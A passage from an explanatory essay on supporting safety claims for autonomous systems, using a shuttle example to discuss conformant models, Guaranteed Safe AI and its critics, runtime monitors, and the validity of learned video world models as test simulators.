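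Some conditions will remain off the list, and the team can reserve part of the permitted risk for them. If it reserves half, or one collision in 200,000 encounters, and assumes that every encounter in an unlisted condition ends in a collision, it only has to show that such encounters occur no more than once in 200,000. For 95% confidence, this takes about 600,000 encounters with no unlisted conditions. That is twice as many as a direct test of the whole claim would need, but ordinary buses with cameras could collect them before the shuttle carries anyone, because the weather is the same for both vehicles. The count would miss any conditions the shuttle itself causes, and reviewers would have to recognise unlisted conditions when they saw them.

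The people who accept the remaining risk should know what it is. The 2024 version of NASA's standard requires engineers to record the risks of relying on a model-based analysis and to report to decision makers the reasons for accepting them.

No list is complete, but a safety claim needs only a limit on how much harm the omissions can cause. A team can at least try to measure that limit for a shuttle on a fixed route, but has no comparable measure for a public chatbot, because people keep finding new uses for it after release. A developer can support a claim about the discharge letters long before anyone can support one about the chatbot as a whole.

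## From a result in the model to a claim about the real system

Once a team has fixed the route, the weather and the speed limit, it may be able to prove that the shuttle always stops in time. But the proof is about the model's six equations, and its result applies to the real shuttle only if the model is related to the shuttle in the right way. A good average fit isn't enough. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that engineers usually fit models by minimising the average prediction error, which doesn't limit how far the real system can depart from the model on any one occasion.

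### Models that allow more than the real system does

A safety result in the model carries over to the real shuttle if the behaviours the model allows include every behaviour the shuttle can show in the declared context. If none of the behaviours the model allows ends in a collision, the real shuttle has no collisions in that context either. This is why the crude braking model could support the claim better than the more accurate one.

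To build such a model, the team replaces single values with ranges, such as a friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8 and a reaction time of up to 0.7 seconds. At 45 km/h, every stopping distance in the model is then within the sensors' 30-metre reach.

Open choices in a model can also represent what people might do. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends models that list what may happen without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. Such a model can let the car in front brake at any moment, because nobody knows when it will. Engineers can also simplify the model of their own controller by letting it either accelerate or brake wherever both are safe. The same proof then covers any controller that keeps to the permitted choices.

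If the model includes every behaviour the real shuttle can show in the declared context, a safety result in the model also holds for the shuttle, but a collision in the model may not be possible in reality. For example, if the team extends the friction range down to 0.2, the model includes a stop of almost 49 metres, and therefore a collision. This is a false alarm if no road in the declared context is that slippery. If the team extends the range to zero, it can prove nothing useful about a moving shuttle. At the other extreme, a model that allows no behaviour makes every claim vacuously true, but it fails the inclusion test because the real shuttle moves.

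### Testing whether reality stays inside the model

Engineers can compute a model's reachable set, which contains every output, such as a position or speed, that the model allows at a given moment. The model is reachset-conformant if this set contains every output the real system can produce at that moment, in every possible test. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because if the real shuttle can reach a position that the model excludes, the claim "the shuttle is never there" is true in the model but false on the road. If the team needs only one particular claim to transfer, it can tolerate some departures from the model, such as stops that are shorter than the model allows.

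Reachable sets leave out how one moment is connected to the next. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give the example of a resting pendulum that receives a single push to the left or right. It may be on either side at the next two measurements, but it is always on the same side both times. The two reachable sets, taken separately, also permit left followed by right. This does not matter for a claim that the pendulum never swings too far, but it does for a requirement about the order of events, such as "once the brakes engage, they stay engaged until the shuttle stops". For such requirements, Lützow and colleagues use a stricter relation, trace conformance, under which the model must be able to reproduce each whole sequence. A third relation, simulation conformance, also covers the system's internal states, so engineers have to measure those too.

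All three definitions refer to every possible test, but engineers can run only some tests. Conformance testing therefore compares a finite number of measurements with what the model allows. One measurement outside that range shows that the model is not conservative. If every measurement falls inside it, the real system may still behave in ways the model doesn't allow under conditions nobody has tested, such as wet leaves before November.

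*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a car brake. The team ran eight hard stops from 100 km/h on a test bench, preparing the brake differently each time. In one test the disc was wet during the stop, and in another it had corroded for several days. A single conventional model fitted to six of the stops had a mean squared error in brake pressure roughly 8 to 16 times as large as that of models fitted to each stop separately. The team then added ranges of uncertainty to the model, just wide enough to enclose the same six stops. The resulting sets also enclosed the two stops the team had held back.

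This was an easy check, because both of those stops were on a dry disc and the wet and corroded ones had gone into building the model. The bench also commanded the same pressure every time and used one disc and one set of pads throughout. Lützow and colleagues say themselves that a practically useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied inputs. Their formula for the expected probability that a new test stays inside the model shows how many:

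expected coverage ≥ 1 − (number of fitted parameters) / (number of tests + 1)

With six fitted parameters, six tests guarantee only that an expected 14% of stops will fall within the model's predicted set. Raising that share to 99% takes 599 tests, and reducing the expected share outside the set to one in 100,000 takes about 600,000. The share outside is a cautious figure for a safety claim, because a stop can fall outside the predicted set without ending in a collision. The formula also applies only if the new test is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the tests carries no information. A November stop on leaves is not exchangeable with stops made in July, so the guarantee would not cover it even after 600,000 July tests.

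A change of design has the same effect. If the operator fits new brake pads, the old tests no longer support the guarantee. The team can use judgement to widen the ranges and then repeat the safety analysis, but Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say the result carries no statistical guarantee until the team has measurements of the new pads.

Conformant models of parts also provably combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts work in sequence, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For a system with five parts, each available in three versions, engineers would need to analyse only 15 part models instead of 243 possible configurations. The statistical guarantee holds only if the tests of each part resemble how the complete system will use it, so a brake supplier that tests only hard stops can't provide a guarantee for gentle ones.

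### How far ahead a small error matters

Instead of enclosing the real behaviour in ranges, a team can calculate how far the shuttle might depart from a single prediction. Suppose the model predicts that the shuttle will keep a gap of 1 metre from a pedestrian on the kerb. Its prediction of the shuttle's sideways speed is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s. Existing errors also grow, because a shuttle that has left its predicted line is probably pointing in a slightly wrong direction too. If they grow at a rate of 0.5 per second, an error of 1 metre adds another half metre per second. When the prediction starts from an exact position, the error after t seconds is at most:

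error(t) ≤ (0.1 / 0.5) × (e^(0.5t) − 1)

| Time ahead | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.13 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.34 m |
| 4 seconds | 1.3 m |
| 6 seconds | 3.8 m |

The model therefore supports the 1-metre gap for 2 seconds but not for 6. The limit is just under 3.6 seconds. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the shuttle takes 3.7 seconds to stop from 45 km/h, including half a second before the brakes act, and by then the error could slightly exceed the gap. From 30 km/h it stops in 2.6 seconds, and the error by then is at most 0.54 metres.

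To support the gap for the full 6 seconds, the team would have to reduce the speed error to about a quarter of its present value, or 0.026 m/s. It could also remeasure the shuttle's position every 2 seconds and restart the prediction each time. The error in each measurement would also grow, by a factor of 2.7 over 2 seconds, so each measurement would have to be accurate to within 24 centimetres. New measurements help only if the shuttle can still act on them, and it has few options left once it is braking as hard as it can on a slippery road.

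The bound is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. But the bound is only as reliable as the evidence for the 0.1 and the 0.5, and both values have to hold throughout the declared context. If the crew measured both on dry asphalt, the table can't be relied on for a shuttle that starts to slide.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes extending this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems. In its architecture, a safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier checks the outputs against the specification before they take effect. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative. The AI can remain uninterpretable because the guarantee depends on the verifier's check.

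The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
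| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The condition "if it succeeded" matters because the shuttle's six equations would fit level 3 once experts had audited them, yet could still lack a value for wet leaves. A higher level gives reviewers better ways to find such a gap, but it does not show that the validity envelope covers the declared context.

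The verifier has its own scale, from no guarantee at level 0 to a proof that people can read and check at level 10. The paper classes levels 8 to 10 as strong, because at these levels there is at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked. All of these results are relative to the world model, so the paper gives a simple formula to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, it should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

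If ε is 0.0001 and an encounter lasts one minute at ten steps per second, the bound is 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.94. Even with a flawless proof, a model that is right 99.99% of the time could therefore allow failures in about 6% of encounters. After an hour, the bound is below 0.03. To support the claim of one shuttle collision in 100,000 encounters, ε would have to be about 1.7 in 100 million.

The formula gives no way to establish such a small ε. Doing so with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 180 million steps without an error. Those steps would fill 300,000 encounters, as many as a direct test of the safety claim would need. The model still helps, because the team can compare its predictions with measurements on any journey, with or without a pedestrian. But the errors that matter occur in encounters, and an ordinary journey may contain few of the conditions that cause them.

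### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the paper, launched the programme, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan included demonstrations in physical settings with quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA has since dropped the second round of funding for such applications, but first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. The team on one of these projects has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

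In May 2026 ARIA published a revised thesis that focuses on open-source tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in actual use. Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

ARIA says it made the change because frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected. The programme still names energy grids and clinical trials as possible areas for demonstrations, but most of the new work is currently on computer systems, which engineers designed and can often inspect line by line. Success there would be valuable but would be limited evidence that anyone can build an adequate world model of a street.

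### The objection that the guarantee is only about the model

Critics doubt that such a world model is possible for the threats that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any model of the physical world is an approximation. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but not to prove that it would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof.

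Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about the three-part architecture in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on analysing the threats directly.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that the model behind a guarantee must be correct but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson considers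 unobtainable for most AI threats.

Road tests rest on assumptions too, for example that next year's pedestrians will behave like this year's, but that doesn't mean all methods rely on their assumptions equally. A track test of the real shuttle needs no equation for braking, whereas the proof fails if any equation it uses is wrong in a way that understates the danger. Reviewers also can't challenge an assumption they can't see, and the shuttle's model left out parked vans without stating that it assumed there were none.

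The paper also argues that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be true of a model inside the AI, but it does not show that people could audit such a model or use it to prove anything.

A model must also be wide enough to include all real behaviour and still narrow enough to prove something useful, which may not be possible. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that such a model is feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and considers it better suited to power grids and supply chains. This narrower scope makes the claim more plausible but leaves out many of the systems that worry the critics.

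Their dispute about DNA synthesis shows that what must be modelled depends on the specification. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replies under the same post that the proposal was for the machine to make only sequences on an approved list. A proof about that machine requires a model of the machine but not of the body. Whoever approves the list, such as a biosafety board, must then judge whether each sequence is harmful. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this moves the hard problem, but it moves to people who could decide each case on ordinary evidence.

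Monitoring a system in operation is useful because the available guarantees hold only while the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor can check that condition. Hatfield-Dodds also comments that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, but that would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

A simple monitor might raise an alarm when the shuttle comes within a metre of a pedestrian, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, observe that software can often stop and recover when it violates a property, but a vehicle cannot go back in time. A vehicle's monitor therefore has to check a stricter condition that still leaves time to act.

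ModelPlex, an earlier method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives this condition from the verified model. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes the argument in two parts. Before operation, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. During operation, the monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have gone from the first to the second. If it could, the proof covers the second state too. The check is only arithmetic, so it can run quickly on board.

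The model assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, so under full braking the shuttle must slow by at least 0.39 m/s every tenth of a second. If it slows only from 12.5 to 12.3 m/s in that time, the second measurement is impossible under the model, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor infers friction from the change in speed, and the speed sensor has errors. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, a measured fall of 0.45 m/s might be a real fall of only 0.25 m/s, which would mean a friction coefficient of about 0.25. To rule this out, the monitor must require a measured fall of at least 0.59 m/s. It would then raise an alarm on a typical wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, even if both readings were perfect. Comparing readings half a second apart solves that problem, because a coefficient of 0.44 is then enough to pass when the readings are accurate, but the shuttle travels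 about 6 metres in that time.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller can preserve safety after an alarm, under conditions that differ for the two kinds of violation. If the controller issues a forbidden command, such as 50 km/h in rain, the monitor can replace it before it reaches the motor. If the physical world has departed from the model, the fallback would have had to act when the departure began. A shuttle that first detects the wet leaves while braking for a pedestrian can't regain grip by changing the command.

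### Noticing that the context has changed

Other monitors check the surroundings for signs that the vehicle has left its declared context. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents one for cars that park themselves. The method uses a fault tree to trace a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, back to measurable conditions, including fog, rain, light and speed. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with evidence about the object detector and its training data. As the car drives, the network uses current observations to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

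They also propose learning the limits of the operating domain from simulated drives. Their example rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h without rain, with the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside the domain and another puts it inside. A satisfiability check would find this conflict before the rules were used in a car.

Even a consistent monitor will sometimes miss an exit from the context. Suppose the shuttle meets a pedestrian on wet leaves in one encounter out of 1,000, and the monitor recognises the leaves 99% of the time. The monitor then misses the leaves in one encounter out of 100,000. If every miss ends in a collision, these collisions alone reach the limit that the safety claim permits. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor recognises leaves at least 99% of the time takes about 300 encounters with leaves, without a miss. If the monitor also raises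 a false alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false, and the operator will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

### A safe way out

An alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a trustworthy backup system, because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. Stopping the car can also be dangerous, for example on a tram crossing.

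The fallback also determines what the monitor has to detect, and how early. With leaves on the road and a friction coefficient of 0.2, the shuttle has to slow to 35 km/h to stop within 30 metres. Slowing from 45 to 35 km/h on the wet asphalt before the leaves takes about 14 metres, including the distance travelled during a half-second reaction time. A camera therefore has to recognise the leaves at least 14 metres ahead. A monitor based on wheel slip can't do this, however accurate it is, because it detects the leaves only when the wheels are on them.

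Ammann describes a design that includes the fallback from the start. An advanced controller may take any action as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. Before each step, the system predicts a short way ahead, and the backup takes over if the advanced controller is about to leave the region from which recovery is possible. Engineers then need to predict the advanced controller's behaviour over only a couple of steps, which avoids most of the error that builds up over longer times. They still need to show that the backup works from every state in that region, including on leaves.

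Ma and colleagues propose using the world model itself to help with this decision. Their risk-informed world model predicts the consequences of each possible action, including whether the vehicle could recover afterwards. It also outputs its uncertainty and any assumption that current evidence does not support. A separate safety filter then accepts, changes or rejects the action. At an unprotected left turn with a blocked view, the car could turn, adjust its timing, creep forward to see more, wait, or abandon the turn if it has a safe way to do so.

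Creeping forward is a sensible response to uncertainty because the vehicle gathers the missing evidence at low speed. Most monitors allow only two responses, carrying on or falling back. Ma and colleagues present a research direction that they have not yet tested in experiments. They suggest measuring how often such a system accepts an unsafe action and how often it holds back unnecessarily. The tests would need to include hazards missing from the model, such as the parked vans, because the model contains no assumption about them for the system to report.

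## Learned world models as judges of safety tests

To test how the shuttle reacts when someone steps out from behind a parked van, the team needs camera images, but the team's six equations produce only numbers. A video-generating world model can supply the images, starting from a photograph of the street. The shuttle's policy, the software that turns camera images into driving commands, issues a command, and the world model generates the next few frames as they might look if the shuttle carried it out. The policy responds to those frames with another command, the model generates more frames, and the loop continues for a few seconds. A person or another AI model then checks the video to see whether the shuttle hit anyone. After thousands of such runs, the team has a collision rate without putting anyone in front of a vehicle.

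### When the simulator is the doubtful part

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that testing a policy in a learned video model reverses the usual position in safety testing. Normally engineers doubt the policy and trust the simulator, because they built the simulator from parts they can check against physics or recordings. A video model is also learned, and nobody has verified it any more than the policy it is supposed to test. If the video shows no collision, the policy may have braked in time, or the model may have generated a pedestrian who faded away.

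Some neural simulators avoid part of this problem by reconstructing a real scene from a recording, which engineers can then compare with the result. Oefinger and colleagues are concerned with models that generate new scenes, for which no recording exists. Engineers can still stage some of these scenes and compare them with the model's output, so Oefinger and colleagues go too far when they call the gap between generated scenes and reality immeasurable for lack of a recording. The highest level of their own scheme depends on such comparisons. But the scenes that are too dangerous to stage are often the reason for using the model.

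### Actions missing from the training data

A driving model usually learns from logs in which human drivers chose the actions. It learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. This estimate is reliable only for actions that the drivers took in similar situations, and the policy under test may choose other actions. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

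Suppose the logs contain 10,000 approaches to a pedestrian standing in the lane. The drivers braked in 9,990 of them and kept going in the other ten because the pedestrian was already stepping back onto the kerb. From these logs, a model may learn that pedestrians step back when a vehicle keeps going. If the team tests a faulty policy that never brakes, the model's video shows the pedestrian stepping back each time, and the policy passes. This confuses observing an action with setting it, the same problem the operator had with the logs when they wanted to switch off the slowing rule. More footage of careful drivers would not help. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that the gap concerns the consequences of actions, and that a large, visually varied dataset can still have it.

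The first version of *WorldGym* (2025), a video model for testing robot arms, illustrates how large the resulting errors can be. Its developers compared it with a conventional physics simulator. The model underestimated the success rate of a policy whose recordings had helped to train it in all four groups of tasks, for example predicting 69% where the simulator gave 91%. When the developers added the lowest level of random noise to the policy's movements, the policy succeeded in 9% of attempts, but the model predicted 50%. At the highest level, the policy never succeeded, and the model predicted 12%.

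The errors changed direction once the actions became unfamiliar. An engineer who adjusted the predictions upwards because of the first comparison would have made the second set less accurate. The engineers who discounted the alarming prediction for Columbia took the same kind of risk.

Developers can add recordings of failures to the training data, but *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current designs still do not reliably capture the effects of actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a common symptom, in which the generated robot completes a task even though the grasp actually failed. The paper's model, which had extra training on alternative actions, reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator.

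### Five levels of admissibility

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a video model has to climb, in order, before its verdicts count as safety evidence:

| Level | Evidence required | What one may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video resembles real footage and stays stable over time | Nothing about the tested policy |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos | The simulated world responds to the policy |
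| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and a declared time horizon; the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them | Verdicts are valid within those limits |
| L3, failure-attributable | Known signs of failure at the limits, and a way to tell simulator errors from policy errors | Engineers can tell what caused a failure, but verdicts outside the limits still do not count |
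| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes within the limits | Good results in the simulator predict good results in reality |

The limits at L2 are a validity envelope, but one that is hard to specify. The team could write down the conditions in which it measured friction, but a video model's envelope depends on the distribution of its training data, which no list of conditions describes exactly. One proposed way to detect an unfamiliar input is to train several models and see whether their predictions disagree. This can catch many problems, but if all the models were trained on data from the same careful drivers, they may all wrongly predict that the pedestrian steps back.

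Oefinger and colleagues present the levels as a first proposal and say that nobody has yet established whether they are sufficient or in the right order.

### Vista and Epona

They tried the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. The test used 400 clips from the nuScenes driving dataset, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. For each clip they gave the model a starting scene and a path to follow, then examined the video it generated.

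| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvre followed | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Usable horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

The video distance compares features that a neural network extracts from generated and real clips. It measures whether the two sets look alike overall and does not take the commands into account. For the next two rows, a separate model, the ACT-Estimator, inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from each video. Random guessing would match the command in 12.5% of cases, so both models reach L1. On real clips, the estimator's paths were off by 0.77 metres on average, and its manoeuvre labels were right about 94% of the time.

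Vista therefore produces the more realistic video, and Epona follows commands better. One pair of models can't show how often a model has one quality without the other, and these two also differ in design, training data and size. But *World-in-World* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result, in which visual quality alone did not guarantee task success and controllability mattered more.

The usable horizon is the longest time over which the average distance from the commanded path stays within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane. This test is lenient because the average includes the first moments, when the car has had little time to drift. The average grows roughly in proportion to time, so the distance at the end is about twice the average. After 3.2 seconds, Epona's car is typically about 3.4 metres from where it should be, although some of that may be along the lane rather than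 across it.

The shuttle needs 3.7 seconds to stop from 45 km/h on the most slippery wet asphalt, which is longer than even the better horizon. Both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop, and the safety claim is about stopping.

Using such a model for braking has a more basic problem. Oefinger and colleagues measured whether the generated car followed the commanded path, but a real car can't always do that. If the command is to stop within 26 metres, a model that follows commands perfectly will show the shuttle stopping within 26 metres on wet leaves, where the real shuttle needs 46. The L2 check against measured physics is meant to catch this error, but they did not carry it out. They also did not test whether the models could detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs, and they tested nothing at L3 or L4. Their results therefore establish only L1 and a time limit on it.

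One way around the braking problem is to use the video model only to generate images and have another component compute the motion. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates sensor images inside a driving simulator whose other components handle traffic and physics. Friction would then remain a number that the test crew can check.

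### Comparisons with real robots

Most of the evidence for L4 comes from robot arms. WorldGym's later version was tested on 17 real tasks with three policies, each starting from ten photographs per task. According to PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the published paper, the best policy succeeded 67% of the time in the model and 71% in reality, the second 24% and 20%, and the third 16% and 19%. Across the 51 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between success rates in the model and in reality was 0.785.

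The model ranked the three policies in the right order, but the best one was easy to identify because it was 50 points ahead. The other two differed by only 1.5 points in reality, which is two or three trials out of 170. That difference could easily be chance, so matching the order of those two is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) reported a larger comparison from Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot data and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, on five tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored each 8-second video as a success or a failure. The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

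They also tested unfamiliar scenes by editing photographs to change the background, add a soft toy or introduce a new object for the robot to handle, then rebuilding those scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least and new objects most. The correlation was 0.86, and the predicted success rates were again too low. Every policy did badly with new objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart. In total, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

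Papers on newer systems report closer agreement with real-world results. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies' scores in the world model had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world robot trials, and the comparison took 100 hours of GPU time. Agreement also depends heavily on the training method. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its average correlation with real outcomes from 0.602 to 0.885 by adding supervision of the physical state.

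### Why a good ranking says little about risk

A correlation does not change if every prediction is wrong by the same factor. Suppose three shuttle policies really hit a pedestrian in 1, 2 and 4 out of 1,000 encounters, and the model predicts 1, 2 and 4 out of 100,000. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but every policy is 100 times as dangerous as the model predicts. The first policy would seem to meet the shuttle's limit of one collision in 100,000 encounters.

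Real models make less regular errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a comparison model on eight policies against a physics simulator. The model's predicted success rates had a 0.91 correlation with the simulator's, but were 12 to 18 percentage points too low for the three best policies. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. This is a good result for choosing between policies that succeed 29% to 85% of the time, but 2.8 percentage points is 2,800 times the collision rate that the shuttle's claim permits.

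Even for choosing between policies, a high correlation is a weak guarantee. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how far a team's success rate could fall below the best achievable if it used a published correlation to pick a policy for each task. None of the 51 correlations in eleven robotics papers guaranteed a success rate within five percentage points of the best choice. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points. One reason is that a model can reach a high correlation largely by predicting which tasks are easy. If every policy can push a block and none can fold a shirt, a model that predicts this can achieve a high correlation without distinguishing one policy from another.

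These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. For WorldGym, Viola found that the correlation was enough to guarantee picking the best single policy for all 17 tasks together. A team that only wants to decide which policies to test in a real trial can often accept that kind of evidence. It should still be careful with a new design. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a model that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

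The studies also measured task success rather than harm. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated the WorldGym test with another judge and reports that the judge receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each video. Those frames usually show whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but if the robot knocked against somebody's hand at frame 10, the judge would not see it.

### Rewriting a claim to fit its evidence

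Wang and colleagues offer a template that makes such gaps visible. A claim has to state the operating assumptions and the version of the model, what the method affects, the metric and test conditions, and the deepest level at which anybody has demonstrated a consequence. There are four levels:

- **Model:** whether the predictions are correct.
- **Planning:** whether using them leads to the right choice.
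- **Behaviour:** what happens when the system acts.
- **Operational:** whether safety lasts through long use, updates and faults.

If a field is empty, the claim counts as incomplete, and readers are not supposed to fill the gap with a generous guess.

A separate grade records how directly the evidence concerns the world model, not the quality of that evidence. E1 evidence tests the learned model itself, and E2 evidence tests a neighbouring component, such as a controller. E3 evidence tests a whole system without isolating the model's contribution, and E4 evidence is background. The Vista and Epona experiment is E1 evidence, but only at the model level, because no policy was driving.

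Take the claim "Tests in the Veo simulator show that a robot is safe to deploy". The template speaks of what a method changes, so for a simulator one has to substitute what it predicts. The Google DeepMind study then supports something like this:

A fine-tuned Veo 2 accurately predicted which of eight versions of one robot policy would succeed more often in real trials, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The test covered a two-armed tabletop robot in 8-second episodes of five tasks similar to the training data. People scored success across 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

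This is E1 evidence at the behaviour level, because real robots carried out the tasks. The claim no longer includes the word "safe", because nobody measured a rate of harm. To justify using the word, the researchers would have to name a harm, such as touching a person's hand, set a limit, and compare predicted and real rates of that harm. If the robot works for longer than eight seconds, they would also need evidence from longer episodes.

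### Rare scenes and shared errors

The best argument for these models is that they can show scenes nobody could responsibly stage. Choromanski and colleagues used theirs to look for dangerous behaviour by editing hazards into pictures of a tabletop. In the video, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

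Once a real test reproduces a dangerous behaviour found with the video model, the finding stands, even if the model is inaccurate on average. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because that result depends on the model being right about every scene. The study gives examples but does not count the model's false alarms or the hazards it missed.

Learned world models are also attractive because they can run many trials. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports more than 324,000 simulated robot trials, about 200 times the number of real trials in the Veo study. Running this many trials is useful for finding rare failures, provided that the simulator and the policy do not fail in the same situations.

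A learned world model and the policy it tests may well share blind spots if both learned from similar data. Suppose few people in the training videos wear dark raincoats, and a shuttle's policy doesn't recognise those who do. An accurate simulation of a million encounters would show 100 collisions, ten times the permitted rate. If one video model loses pedestrians at random in 1% of encounters, the test still shows about 99 collisions. If another loses only the people in dark raincoats, the test shows none. The second model loses pedestrians a hundred times less often, but the unsafe policy passes its test, and would still pass if the test ran ten million encounters.

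Wang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure. In the Google DeepMind study, the policies, the image editor and the model that filtered the safety scenarios all belonged to the Gemini family, and Gemini models had written captions for Veo's training data. Whether these models share any blind spots is unknown. The human scorers and the real trials were independent checks, which a developer would lose by replacing both with AI judges to save time.

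For the shuttle, the team could train the video model on data from another operator's vehicles and cameras. This would help with raincoats if the other operator runs in a wetter town. But careful drivers everywhere share some habits, such as braking for pedestrians, so the team would also need recordings from a test track, where a vehicle can keep going towards a dummy.

### Oversight of the learned environment

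A test report doesn't show outsiders which data the simulator and the policy shared. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes making this kind of question part of AI oversight. It builds on a Stanford HAI brief, which observes that AI rules have mainly covered the content a system generates and the actions it may take. Rules of either kind don't cover a simulated world that looks right but is wrong. An error in that world can affect every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it, so the post calls for deployers to establish the environment's validity before anyone depends on it.

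The duty would depend on a model's intended use, not its class. A studio could use a video model to make film backgrounds without validating its physics, but a manufacturer would have to validate the same model's physics before using it to certify a vehicle. The post also calls for real-world validation before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, protection against tampering with the simulator's data, and records of the model and simulator versions. Version records matter because an update to the video model can turn a failed test into a pass even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

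UN rules already require manufacturers of driverless vehicles to assess the credibility of their virtual tools. The proposal would extend a similar demand to warehouse robots and anything else whose safety case relies on a learned environment. It lists questions for the deployer, including where the representation stops being reliable, whether anyone has independently tested the transfer to reality, and who can stop the deployment. It does not set thresholds, and its author considers a rigid regime premature while the science is incomplete.

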